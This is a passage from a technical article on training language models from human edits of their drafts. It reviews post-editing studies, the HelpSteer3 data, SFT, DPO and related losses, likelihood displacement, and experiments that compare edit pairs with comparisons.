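Even so, a change was strong evidence of a problem. Of the words students changed, 60% had needed at least some change, compared with only 3% of the words they left alone.

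Some kinds of edit were necessary more often than others. Most insertions (84%), changes of word form (70%) and word replacements (67%) were necessary, but 70% of deletions and 80% of changes in word order were not. Finnish word order is fairly free, and most of the deletions removed pronouns that are optional in Finnish. A program learning from these students should therefore give more weight to an added word than to a deleted one. In a language with stricter word order, reordering would probably be better evidence that the original needed changing.

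The study included only five students, and the two researchers decided themselves which edits were necessary. Professionals might not be more restrained. Stasimioti and Sosoni (2021), in *Investigating post-editing*, found that experienced English-to-Greek translators tended to overcorrect machine translations.

### Unnecessary to whom?

Whether an edit is necessary depends on the brief. The Finnish draft had two translations of "output", both correct. Koponen and Salmi counted making them match as unnecessary because the students were doing a light edit, but they note that consistency would matter more in a full edit.

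How much a preferential edit reveals also depends on whose text it is. Changing "Dear Mr. Okafor" to "Hi Sam" is preferential by de Almeida's test, because the first greeting is grammatical, clear and accurate. Yet it may be the most useful edit the woman makes, since a program that writes her emails should greet her friends as she does. But a hired editor's fondness for "handelte sich um" doesn't show what the speaker or the audience wanted.

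Filtering out every preferential edit would therefore discard evidence of people's taste along with the noise. For someone editing her own email, a better test is whether she would mind if the program undid the change. She would mind losing "Hi Sam" but probably wouldn't notice if "this may cause" came back.

### How the task affects what people change

The people who corrected translations for Kreutzer and colleagues changed almost every sentence, perhaps because the instructions covered how to delete, insert and replace words but not what to do with a sentence that was already fine. Someone asked to correct a translation may reasonably assume that it contains a mistake.

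In *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?* (Fischer and Läubli, 2020), ten in-house translators at an insurance company edited business documents and left most of the text alone. A translation system trained on the company's own texts had produced half of the segments (mostly sentences or headings), and professional translators had written the other half from scratch. Fischer and Läubli told the editors that a machine had translated everything, and asked them to fix spelling and grammar but not style.

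| | Human segments changed | Machine segments changed |
|---|---|---|
| German to English | 20 of 150 (13%) | 37 of 150 (25%) |
| German to French | 67 of 237 (28%) | 90 of 238 (38%) |
| German to Italian | 65 of 244 (27%) | 50 of 248 (20%) |

In English, the editors left three-quarters of the machine's segments unchanged. In Italian, they changed more of the human segments than of the machine's, though that difference could be due to chance.

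The instruction to ignore style probably helped, as did the time limit. Each editor had 90 minutes for 150 segments, or 36 seconds per segment, and three of the ten didn't finish. The system was also better suited to its texts than the one used for the TED talks, and the editors were professionals. The two studies differ in too many ways to show how much of the gap comes from the instructions.

The human segments are a useful check because a professional had already considered them finished. Some still contained real mistakes, but in Italian, editors changed 65 of them and flagged at most 30 for a wrong term, an omission or a typographical error. They must have changed at least 35 for another reason, which could have been spelling or grammar, which they had no box to flag, or taste. One editor commented that the machine had "overcorrected" a segment that a person had written.

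### Editors who followed their own opinions

Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA also found over-editing, on a much larger scale, when they collected the *HelpSteer3* data. They took prompts from publicly shared conversations, had a range of language models answer them, and recruited more than 7,000 annotators in over 80 countries.

Each annotator who reviewed a reply wrote two to ten sentences of feedback, and a different person then edited the reply. After leaving out the near-perfect and hopeless replies, Wang and colleagues had 14,461 replies with edited versions.

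Splitting judging from editing matters because editors have to repair any serious flaw they point out, which gives them an incentive not to mention it. Annotators who only write feedback don't have that incentive. In the early rounds, many editors disagreed with the feedback and made the changes they thought were needed. The researchers inspected a sample of these disagreements and found that the feedback writers were right much more often.

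One prompt was just "Tourism marriage", and the reply was a long list of facts about destination weddings. The feedback was that some points were generic, such as the one about "unique experiences". One editor followed the feedback and removed only that point. Another also cut a point about the local economy, added a sentence about vendors' prices, and wrote a new ending about couples who marry legally at home and hold a symbolic ceremony abroad.

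Wang and colleagues classify the second version as a bad edit because it went beyond the feedback. It isn't necessarily a worse answer, since a couple planning a wedding might find the new ending helpful. But nobody had asked for that ending, so it is evidence of what the editor wanted to read.

They had such replies edited again, which gave them 3,274 replies with both a good and a bad edit. Length is a poor way to spot the bad edits. Those edits tended to shorten the text, but the changes in length had a standard deviation of about 800 characters, and the bad edit of the wedding reply made it longer.

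The guidelines for the feedback also shaped the edits. Annotators who reviewed computer code were encouraged to say whether it had enough explanatory comments. Editors then lengthened code replies by an average of 782 characters, while the average length of other kinds of reply changed by less than 100. Wang and colleagues suspect that the editors were adding comments, explanations, and code to handle unusual cases. Users may well want those things, but we can't tell from the data how many would have asked for them unprompted.

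By contrast, a model that Wang and colleagues trained on the edits copied the draft unchanged about 30% of the time, even when the feedback named clear problems. The human editors had kept most of each draft's opening, so a model could predict most of the words correctly by copying. The researchers fixed this by training a reward model to prefer good edits to both bad edits and unchanged copies, then using it to train the editing model further. As of 5 March 2025, a system that used these methods to criticize and edit several drafts before answering scored 92.7 on Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions whose answers are judged by an AI. That put it ahead of OpenAI's o1-preview (90.4) and DeepSeek R1 (92.3).

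### Changes that come along with another change

Even an editor with no bad habits will change things she doesn't care about, because one edit can require others. Replacing a Finnish verb can require new endings on the nouns around it, just as the German "handelte sich um" required "einen". Koponen and Salmi counted these additional changes as unnecessary if a different verb would have avoided them.

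The same problem arises when a person pushing a robot's arm toward the table accidentally tilts the cup it is holding. *Learning from Physical Human Corrections, One Feature at a Time* (Bajcsy, Losey, O'Malley and Dragan, 2018) tested updating only the feature that the person most likely meant to change. In the user study, people taught the robot better this way than when it updated every feature at once, especially if the task required correcting several features.

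Something similar could work for text. Suppose a program describes each email by a list of features $\phi_i$, such as its length and its number of apologies. For each feature, it could calculate

$$\Delta_i = \frac{\phi_i(y') - \phi_i(y)}{s_i}$$

where $y$ is the draft, $y'$ is the edited version and $s_i$ is how much that feature usually varies from one email to the next. It would then update only the feature with the largest change, up or down.

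Suppose the woman deletes the 11-word apology. If emails typically vary by 20 words and by 0.4 apologies, then relative to that variation, the length has changed by −0.55 and the number of apologies by −2.5. The program infers that she dislikes apologies, but nothing about length. That inference is wrong if she wanted a shorter email, but she will presumably go on to cut long sentences that contain no apology, and those edits will indicate that she prefers shorter emails.

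The rule suits a push better than an edited email, because a push is a single movement, usually with one purpose. When the woman corrects the day and changes the greeting, she means both, and a program that kept only the larger change would ignore the other. The program should therefore split the edit into separate changes before applying the rule, but treat changes that grammar requires together, such as "handelte sich um" and "einen", as one.

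### Checking whether a change was needed

The simplest remedy is to ask editors for their reasons. If the woman notes "wrong day" beside one change and "just sounds better" beside another, a program can treat the two changes differently. Asking about every change would be annoying, so a short summary at the end may be more realistic. The editors for *HelpSteer3* wrote one with each edit. Wang and colleagues then had a language model compare the summary with each piece of feedback, and removed any feedback that the editor seemed to have ignored. A similar comparison could find changes that neither the feedback nor the summary mentions.

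The evidence that reasons make edits more useful for training is mixed. Wang and colleagues trained their editing model on the same edits with and without the written feedback. On Arena Hard, the unedited drafts scored 85.0, the version with feedback scored 86.4, and the version without it scored 84.5, with margins of error of about 1.5 points. On a benchmark of easier questions, the version without feedback scored higher, 67.4 to 64.4.

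A second editor can also help separate faults from taste. Suppose 20 of the 100 phrases in a draft are flawed, and an editor changes 60% of the flawed phrases and 10% of the good ones. She changes 12 flawed phrases and 8 good ones, so 60% of her changes were needed, as with the Finnish students. If a second editor with the same habits works separately, both will change about 7 of the same flawed phrases and fewer than 1 of the same good ones. About 90% of the changes they share were needed.

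Getting that certainty takes twice the work and misses 5 of the 12 real faults that the first editor found. It also requires editors with different tastes. If they learned the same rules at the same translation school, they will make many of the same needless changes. A second editor doesn't help with the woman's emails, because there the program needs to learn her own taste.

A blind check takes less time. Someone who didn't make the edit sees the draft and the edited version, unlabeled and in random order, and says which is better. If comparing two chatbot replies takes 57 seconds and editing one takes 9 to 22 minutes, the check adds only 4% to 11% to the editing time. Wang and colleagues ran a small test of this kind on their finished system, with three annotators for each prompt. Of 44 usable replies, annotators preferred the system's version in 16 cases and the ordinary model's in 7,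 and rated 21 about the same.

An edit pair always marks one version as better, even when a reader sees no difference, as with those 21 ties. A blind check can remove such pairs from the training data, but it tests the edit as a whole. The woman's email would pass easily because of the corrected day, and "any inconvenience caused" would pass with it. To test that phrase separately, the program would have to restore the old phrase, keep the rest of her edit, and ask her which version she prefers.

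## Three ways to train a model on an edit

When a user changes "Tuesday" to "Thursday" in a drafted email and sends it, a program can record the draft, the edited text and the size of the change. Misra and colleagues point out that this record contains three kinds of training data: the edited text as an example to imitate, a preference for the edited text over the draft, and the size of the change as a quantity to reduce.

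| What the program takes from the edit | Training method | What it assumes about the editor |
|---|---|---|
| The edited text, as a target | SFT | She stopped at a good text, not just a better one |
| The edited text and the draft, as a pair | DPO | She left the text better than she found it |
| The edit distance, as a cost | Reinforcement learning | The more she changes, the worse the draft was |

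To learn from the cost, a program first trains a network $f$ to predict how much people will change, given only the prompt and the draft. Training minimizes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(x_i, y_i) - c_i\big)^2$$

where $c_i$ is the edit distance for draft $y_i$. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write drafts with a low predicted cost, with the usual penalty for drifting from its starting point. The edited text plays no part once the program has counted the changes. From the corrected email, the program learns that the draft needed one change, but not that the change was to "Thursday". And if another user deletes the apology, the program treats it as eleven times as bad as the wrong day.

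The three methods also differ in how they treat text the user leaves unchanged. If the user sends a draft untouched, SFT treats it as a good example, and the method that penalizes edits assigns no penalty. DPO learns nothing, because the two texts it compares are identical. In a partly edited draft, the user may leave "Dear Mr. Okafor" in place because of minimal-change bias, and SFT then makes that greeting more likely. DPO doesn't, because the greeting comes before the first change, so its probability is the same in both texts and cancels out.

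### Turning edits into preferences

The balance equation that lets Misra and colleagues apply the Bradley–Terry model to edit pairs is

$$\frac{q(y' \mid x, y)}{q(y \mid x, y')} = \frac{\pi_*(y' \mid x)}{\pi_*(y \mid x)}$$

Here $q(y' \mid x, y)$ is the probability that a person who receives draft $y$ turns it into $y'$. The ideal model, $\pi_*$, produces drafts that people edit little, while staying close to the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It gives each output a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{-c(x,y)/\beta}$, where $c(x,y)$ is the average edit distance for that output. If the ideal model produces one email nine times as often as another, people must be nine times as likely to edit the worse email into the better one as to do the reverse.

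Bradley–Terry preferences follow in two steps. A log can contain the texts $y$ and $y'$ as a pair for only two reasons: either the model wrote $y$ and the person changed it to $y'$, or the model wrote $y'$ and the person changed it to $y$. The chance that $y'$ is the winner is therefore

$$P(y' \succ y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,q(y' \mid y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,q(y' \mid y) + \pi_{\text{ref}}(y')\,q(y \mid y')}$$

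with the prompt left out for brevity. Substituting the balance equation and the formula for $\pi_*$ turns this into

$$P(y' \succ y) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{c(y) - c(y')}{\beta}\right)$$

which is the Bradley–Terry model with $-c/\beta$ as the score. (The paper's last line omits the $\beta$. With it, DPO run at the same $\beta$ moves in the right direction but overshoots the ideal model when $\beta$ is below 1.)

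The assumption is strong. The ideal model gives some probability to anything the starting model might write, so every edit must occasionally happen in reverse. For example, if editors change "Tuesday" to "Thursday", someone must sometimes change "Thursday" back to "Tuesday". The paper's worked example of an editor who satisfies the equation is also peculiar. This editor sometimes chooses the best output and otherwise picks at random from all possible outputs, whatever the draft said.

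A more typical editor finds deleting easier than writing. Suppose a man likes his emails equally well with or without an eleven-word apology. He deletes the apology from 30% of the drafts that have one, because that takes only a swipe, and adds it to 3% of the drafts that don't. By the balance equation, the ideal model should leave the apology out ten times as often as it includes it. In his edits, the ease of deleting looks exactly the same as a preference for short emails.

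The ideal model is supposed to save him work, and leaving out the apology does, but the equation must also hold for his other edits with the same $\beta$. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write either version of any text. The average edit distance is 3.3 words with the apology and 0.33 without, so a tenfold preference for leaving it out requires a $\beta$ of about 1.3. Now suppose he corrects a wrong day 90% of the time and changes a right one to a wrong one 0.1% of the time. The ratio is 900 but the difference is only 0.9 words, which requires a $\beta$ of about 0.13. The equation fails for him because no single $\beta$ fits both edits, since edit distance gives too much weight to the apology and too little to the day.

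### What the theorems promise

Misra and colleagues prove one result for each kind of training. They also assume that a single human edit turns any draft into the best output with probability at least $\gamma$.

With SFT, more data brings the model closer to the behaviour of a once-edited draft, which may still fall short of ideal. The remaining shortfall is at most $1-\gamma$ times the starting model's distance from the ideal one. If $\gamma$ is 0.3, up to 70% of that distance remains however many edits the program collects. People can reduce the shortfall by editing the new model's drafts, which the program then uses to train again. The bound falls to 49% of the original distance after a second round and 34% after a third, though each round needs roughly twice as many edits as the last.

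DPO has no such floor. Given enough pairs, it gets arbitrarily close to the ideal model, even if each edit is only a partial improvement. But the proof relies on the balance equation, and the number of pairs required depends on how well the edits cover the differences that matter between outputs. If nobody edits greetings, for example, the pairs don't determine how the model should greet people.

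Learning from the cost has no floor either, and it doesn't need the balance equation. It works best when the cost is easy to predict and the starting model already writes good drafts fairly often. The amount of data grows with

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi_*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{2}\right]$$

If the ideal model always gives the right day and the starting model does so in one draft out of fifty, this factor is at least 50.

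In all three theorems, success means a low total of how much people will edit plus the penalty for drifting. A model could do well by that standard because its drafts are good, or because its flaws are the kind people don't bother to fix.

### Simulated editors who fix everything or only some things

Misra and colleagues tested SFT and DPO on emails and summaries, using a language model, Qwen 3 32B, in place of human editors. The source articles came from four domains, each with a hidden list of preferences such as "bullet points, parallel structure, brief". The simulated editors were of two kinds: a full fixer, which edited every draft to satisfy the whole list, and a partial fixer, which picked only some of the preferences to apply each time. The model in training, Llama 3.1 8B, was not given the lists and had to infer them from 20,000 edited summaries or 10,000 edited emails.

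The researchers then had each trained model write 200 new drafts for a full fixer, and repeated this three times. The table gives the average edit distance divided by the length of the draft, so lower is better. This value can exceed 1 if the editor adds a lot of text.

| Training method | Summaries, full fixer | Summaries, partial fixer | Emails, full fixer | Emails, partial fixer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
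| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| SFT | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| SFT and DPO in one loss | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the three trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

The last method keeps all three trained models and picks one for each request. It favours the model whose outputs have needed the fewest edits so far, but sometimes tries the others.

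SFT behaved as its theorem predicts. On summaries, it nearly halved the editing when the training edits were complete and did almost nothing when they were partial. DPO beat SFT on both tasks when the edits were partial. The theory doesn't explain why DPO made summaries worse than no training when the edits were complete, or why adding two losses cut the editing to 0.21 when neither alone got below 0.54. The joint loss wasn't reliable either, since with partial edits to emails it did no better than the untrained model. Choosing among the models wasn't the best option in any column, but its largest gap from the best was 0.16, about the same as the joint loss's and far below SFT's 0.58 and DPO's 0.87.

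Models trained with DPO or the joint loss tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit. For every method, the researchers cut off any output once it had repeated 200 characters in a row. The scores therefore reflect the outputs after this cutoff, and DPO might have scored worse without it.

When the researchers tested the same models with a different simulated editor, Llama 3.3 70B, most of the pattern held, but DPO's advantage on summaries with partial edits disappeared, with SFT at 0.77 and DPO at 0.78.

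No people took part, and the researchers list a human study as future work. The partial fixer probably made the results look better than they would with human editors. It skipped different preferences each time, so over thousands of edits every fault got fixed sometimes. People tend to miss the same kinds of fault repeatedly, which leaves SFT and DPO with no corrections of those faults to learn from. The researchers also didn't run the cost-based method because they found it too hard to implement.

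### Are edits preferences "by construction"?

Developers who train translation systems on post-edits usually keep the edited text and discard the draft. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (Berger, Exel and colleagues, 2024) argues that this wastes half the evidence. A post-editor first judges that the draft needs improving and then writes the improved version, rather than choosing between two finished texts. The paper concludes that edits give reliable preferences "by construction".

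It is hard to dispute that an editor means to improve the text, but the edit may not do so. Koponen and Salmi's students made many needless edits and some harmful ones. If each of their edits formed its own pair, the preference label would be arbitrary in about a third of cases and backwards in a twentieth. Labels for pairs of whole sentences are more reliable, because one real correction usually outweighs a needless change in the same sentence.

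The edits that Berger and colleagues used seem to improve the translations on average. They used English text from Wikipedia with edited German translations, and English text from Microsoft Office with edited Russian ones. On XCOMET-XXL, an automatic measure of translation quality, the German drafts scored 94.5 and the edited versions scored 97.0. For Russian, the scores were 91.4 and 93.8.

They trained a multilingual model, Tower-Base, on 7,000 German and 9,290 Russian examples. In place of DPO they used a related loss called IPO:

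$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(h(y_w) - h(y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^{2}, \quad \text{where } h(y) = \frac{s(y)}{\beta}$$

Here $s(y)$ is the same quantity as in DPO, so $h(y)$ is the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed a text's probability. DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between $h(y_w)$ and $h(y_l)$ widens. IPO's loss is lowest when the gap reaches a fixed target, which is 5 for the $\beta$ of 0.1 they used. IPO suits edit pairs because the edited version always wins, so DPO would keep widening the gap without limit. They also tried adding an SFT term to IPO, and running each of these after a round of SFT.

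The evaluation measured what the models had learned by comparing the average probability per token that each model gave to the draft and to the edited version of each held-out translation. It excluded drafts that nobody had edited.

| Training | German: edited version more probable | Russian: edited version more probable | German quality | Russian quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 59.5% | 94.8 | 65.1 |
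| SFT | 61.7% | 57.2% | 97.0 | 93.6 |
| IPO | 68.3% | 62.3% | 97.2 | 72.9 |
| IPO with an SFT term | 67.6% | 62.3% | 97.5 | 93.7 |
| SFT, then IPO | 69.9% | 63.0% | 97.5 | 94.4 |
| SFT, then IPO with an SFT term | 69.3% | 68.4% | 97.6 | 94.8 |

SFT improved the translations but barely changed how often the model favoured the edit over the draft, and for Russian that share fell slightly. This happened because training on the edits also raised the probability of the uncorrected drafts, which the model never saw in training. For Russian, the drafts' probability rose more than the edits'. Berger and colleagues suggest that the two versions are so alike that the network represents them in nearly the same way and can't learn one without the other. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports a similar spillover with DPO, where a single training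 step on one pair also raised the probability of other responses with a similar meaning.

IPO alone had the opposite weakness. Before training, Tower-Base often translated its instructions into Russian instead of the text. IPO widened the gap in probability between edits and drafts but mostly didn't fix this problem, because a model can rank two translations correctly and still give a higher probability to some other output. More than half of the Russian drafts had needed no editing, so the model learned nothing from them during IPO. SFT followed by preference training gave the best results in both languages, since the first stage taught the model to translate and the second taught it to avoid the drafts' mistakes.

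The gains over SFT alone are small, at 0.6 points for German and 1.2 for Russian. The best models scored higher than the human edits, but the researchers had used a smaller version of the same measure to decide when to stop training, which favours the models. This affects the preference rates less. The paper describes the Russian changes as significant only on the training data, but on the held-out test its 95% intervals for SFT (52% to 62%) and the best method (64% to 73%) don't overlap. The best models still assigned a higher probability to the uncorrected draft in about three cases out of ten.

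### How training can make the right text less likely

Berger and colleagues also noticed that after IPO training, the probability of both the drafts and the edited versions had fallen, and that of the drafts had fallen further. This is called likelihood displacement, and the arithmetic of a small edit shows how it can happen.

Suppose a model has written "Lunch is on" and the two possible endings are "Thursday at noon", which is the edited version, and "Tuesday at noon", which is the draft. The probability of an ending is the product of the probabilities of its words. These numbers are invented:

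| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| "Thursday" | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| "at" and then "noon", after "Thursday" | 0.90 each | 0.75 each |
| **"Thursday at noon"** | **0.081** | **0.068** |
| "Tuesday" | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| "at" and then "noon", after "Tuesday" | 0.90 each | 0.60 each |
| **"Tuesday at noon"** | **0.324** | **0.072** |

The right ending was a quarter as likely as the wrong one, and now it is almost as likely. With $\beta$ at 0.1, DPO's loss drops from 0.69 to 0.63, so training has gone well by that measure. But the model is less likely to write "Thursday at noon" than it was before training. The probability of all other endings has risen from 60% to 86%, and the loss doesn't depend on whether those endings are "Thursday at twelve" or "Wednesday".

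The words "Lunch is on" made no difference, because they come before the change and contribute the same amount to both texts. The words "at noon" caused the trouble. The loss falls if they become less likely after "Tuesday", but the network treats "Tuesday" and "Thursday" almost alike, so they become less likely after "Thursday" too.

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, give the general condition. Let $g_w$ be the gradient for the winner, which lists how much each of the model's internal numbers should change to make the winner more likely, and let $g_l$ be the same for the loser. After one small step of DPO, the log-probabilities change by approximately

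$$\Delta \log \pi(y_w) \approx C\big(\lVert g_w\rVert^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y_l) \approx C\big(\langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \lVert g_l\rVert^2\big)$$

where $C$ is a positive number and $\langle g_w, g_l\rangle$ is large when the two gradients point the same way. Take $\lVert g_w\rVert^2 = 4$, $\lVert g_l\rVert^2 = 9$ and $\langle g_w, g_l\rangle = 5$. The winner then changes by $-1$ and the loser by $-4$, in units of $C$. The gap widens by 3 while both texts become less likely.

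The same numbers explain what Berger and colleagues saw with SFT. Without the push against the loser, the winner rises by 4 and the loser by 5. So when two texts are close enough, DPO can lower the edited version, and SFT can raise the draft more than the edited version.

For texts that differ by a single token, Yuan and colleagues prove that a step of DPO doesn't change the probability of the winner's tokens before the edit, raises that of the changed token, and lowers that of the later ones. The proof assumes a simplified model in which the shared later words start out at least as likely after the right token as after the wrong one. The more text follows the change, the more the winner's probability falls. In the woman's email, eleven words follow the corrected day. Yuan and colleagues checked their result by training GPT-2, a small model, to label the mood of tweets. When the answers were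 just "Positive" or "Negative", the right answer became more likely. With "sentiment" added after the label, it became less likely, and with "sentiment based on my judgement" it fell further.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), who coined the term "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment*, found it even with one-word answers, where later words can't be the cause. They trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" on a single prompt. The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained. (Yuan and colleagues' proof that one-word answers are safe doesn't apply here, because it assumes that training adjusts only the last layer of the network, and Razin and colleagues trained all of it.) Displacement can also be harmless. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the words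 that gained were variants such as "yes".

In the worst case in their experiments, they used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse dangerous requests, and its refusal rate on them fell from 74% to 33%. In over 70% of the training pairs, both texts were refusals, so training made one refusal less likely for being slightly worse than the other, and this made refusals less likely in general. An editor who only tidied the wording of a refusal would create the same kind of pair.

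Razin and colleagues also looked for a way to predict which pairs cause displacement. Edit distance was the natural candidate, but in two public datasets it predicted almost nothing. A measure based on the network's internal representations did much better:

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

where $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the network's representations at each position in the winner and the loser. The formula resembles Yuan and colleagues' condition, and higher scores went with larger falls in the winner's probability. The result doesn't clear small edits of suspicion, because those datasets mostly contain separately written responses and few pairs that differ by one word. In high-scoring pairs, the losing text was often the longer one. Deleting an apology makes a pair of that kind, so cuts may cause more displacement than additions, but the experiments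 didn't include human edits.

Razin and colleagues suggest that displacement is often benign, because many models have improved with DPO. But *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes a tendency for DPO to drive the probabilities of both texts toward zero, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still calls displacement a critical issue.

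### Losses for texts that are nearly alike

The most common remedy adds an SFT term to the preference loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \mu \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

$\mu$ sets how strongly training pushes up the probability of the edited text, regardless of what happens to the draft. Misra and colleagues' joint loss has this form, and Berger and colleagues' version uses IPO in place of DPO. In the example with gradients, the added term has to make the push on the winner at least 1.25 times as strong as the push against the loser, or the winner still becomes less likely. Above 1.8 times, the loser becomes more likely too. A developer therefore has to choose $\mu$ to keep the ratio between these limits, which differ from pair to pair. That may be why the joint loss did so well on summaries and so badly on some emails. The SFT term also rewards every flaw that the editor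 left in place, as SFT alone does.

DPO-Positive applies the extra push only when the edited text needs it. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that the method is aimed particularly at pairs with a small edit distance. In Yuan and colleagues' summary, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(s(y_w) - s(y_l) - \mu \max\!\left(0,\ \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}\right)\right)$$

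where $s(y)$ is the same quantity as in DPO. The penalty is zero while the edited text is at least as probable as it was before training. In the lunch example, "Thursday at noon" fell from 0.081 to 0.068, which with $\mu$ at 1 gives a penalty of 0.18. The loss then rises from 0.69 to 0.72, so the change that looked like progress under DPO no longer does. When Yuan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on preferences between summaries, plain DPO lowered the probability of the preferred summaries, while DPO-Positive and several losses with an SFT term raised it.

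Both remedies assume that the edited text deserves to become more likely. Sometimes it doesn't. A hurried editor can improve a poor draft and still leave it worse than what the model usually writes. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, therefore offer two losses and let the developer choose:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}} = -\sigma\big(s(y_w)\big) + \sigma\big(s(y_l)\big)$$

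$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{down}} = \sigma\big(s(y_w)\big) - \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big)$$

APO-zero raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, which suits edits that are better than what the model usually writes. APO-down lowers the probability of both, the loser's more, which suits edits that are worse than what the model usually writes. In training on drafts that GPT-4-turbo had revised, APO-zero gave the best results and APO-down made the model worse.

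APO-zero reduces displacement later in training but doesn't remove its cause. At the start, $s$ is zero for both texts, and the first step goes in the same direction as DPO's. The push on each text then fades as that text's probability moves away from its starting value. Once the loser's probability has fallen a long way, the push on the loser is weaker, so it also lowers the winner's probability less.

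A different approach is to give more weight to the words that the person changed. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, worked with models that describe images. They asked annotators to correct false statements in the descriptions, such as a dog that wasn't there, and collected about 1,400 corrected texts with 2.65 corrected passages each on average. Their method is DPO with the log-probability of each text replaced by

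$$\frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{\text{unchanged}} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) + \kappa \sum_{\text{changed}} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\right], \qquad N = n_{\text{unchanged}} + \kappa\, n_{\text{changed}}$$

where $n$ counts the tokens of each kind and $\kappa$ is 5. If we count words instead of tokens, "Thursday" carries 15% of the weight in the corrected email, where equal weighting would give it 3%. The eleven words after it count for correspondingly less, so they should pull the right email down less. Yu and colleagues' main aim was to direct the lesson to the right place, though, and the weighting reduces displacement without ruling it out. It improved only slightly on plain DPO, with false statements in 55.5% of responses against 57.5%.

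The extra weight goes to every change, including needless ones. If the woman also turns "this may cause" into "caused", the new word counts five times as much as the words around it, just as "Thursday" does. Extra weight therefore makes most sense for checked corrections, or for annotators who work to a narrow brief like Yu and colleagues'. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* lists newer methods that learn from the data which tokens to emphasize, or choose them by how common they are. Those methods could work even without a record of the edits.

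Developers can also keep the loss unchanged and remove pairs with high similarity scores. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, refusal rates rose more than they did with an added SFT term. This filtering suits comparisons, where a developer can easily collect more pairs, but it suits edits badly because the pairs it is most likely to drop may be the small corrections that show exactly where the fault was.

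D'Oosterlinck and colleagues give nearly the opposite advice. They recommend collecting pairs that differ as little as possible, so that a model doesn't learn from irrelevant differences. The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because the "minimal" revisions that D'Oosterlinck and colleagues used still differed from the drafts by 1,108 characters on average. They also got their best results with APO-zero, while Razin and colleagues were filtering data for plain DPO. Neither paper directly tests a correction as small as "Thursday".

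## Experiments that train language models on edits and on comparisons

Researchers can test whether edits make better training data than comparisons by training one copy of a model on each and asking people which copy writes better. The closest thing to such a test is *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, by Sky CH-Wang and three colleagues. People made all of its comparisons, but for the edits they only marked the passages they disliked, and the model rewrote them.

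### Comparisons against marked passages

CH-Wang and colleagues collected Yelp reviews, news stories, Wikipedia pages and AI research papers. GPT-4.1 wrote difficult requests about them, such as one for a staff training programme inspired by a customer's review. The small model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered each request twice. Four annotators then highlighted what they liked and disliked in both answers, ticked reasons from a list, and chose the better answer.

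In 277 answers, the annotators highlighted 145 passages they liked and 1,303 they disliked. The highlights averaged about 80 words, so most of the complaints were about whole sentences or paragraphs rather than single words. The model received the highlights and the annotators' reasons, then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, from the start of the answer to the end. Each rewrite produced a new version of the answer, and any two consecutive versions form an edit pair.

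The researchers trained several copies of Llama, each on a different selection from this material. Four people and an AI judge then compared the copies' answers to new requests. The results are Elo ratings, where a lead of $d$ points means an expected win rate of $1/(1+10^{-d/400})$.

| Training data | Pairs | Elo from people | Elo from the AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1383 | 1355 |
| Final versions only, with SFT | – | 1377 | 1353 |
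| Comparisons | 277 | 1465 | 1376 |
| Draft and version with the first fault fixed | 277 | 1525 | 1435 |
| Draft and final version | 277 | 1612 | 1617 |
| Single steps, cut to an equal number | 277 | 1620 | 1602 |
| All single steps | 1,303 | 1634 | 1629 |

(The paper gives 277 pairs for comparisons too, though 277 answers shown two at a time would ordinarily yield about half that many.)

The model trained on all the single steps leads the one trained on comparisons by 169 points, which means it should win about 73% of the time. The 95% interval for that lead runs from 4 to 247 points, which corresponds to winning between 51% and 81% of the time. The interval is wide because people made only 263 judgments among seven models, about 13 for each pair.

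The paper tests each model only against the top-rated one. By people's judgments, the original model, the SFT model and the comparison model are all significantly worse than the top model, while the gaps among the models trained on edit pairs could be due to chance. The only significant human result between edits and comparisons is therefore for a model trained on 1,303 edit pairs and one trained on 277 comparisons. With equal numbers, the edit model led by 155 points, but the paper gives no interval for that lead. The AI judge's results, based on 2,898 judgments, are clearer. They put the comparison model 207 to 291 points behind the top model, and the model trained on an equal number of single steps between 76 points behind and 28 ahead.

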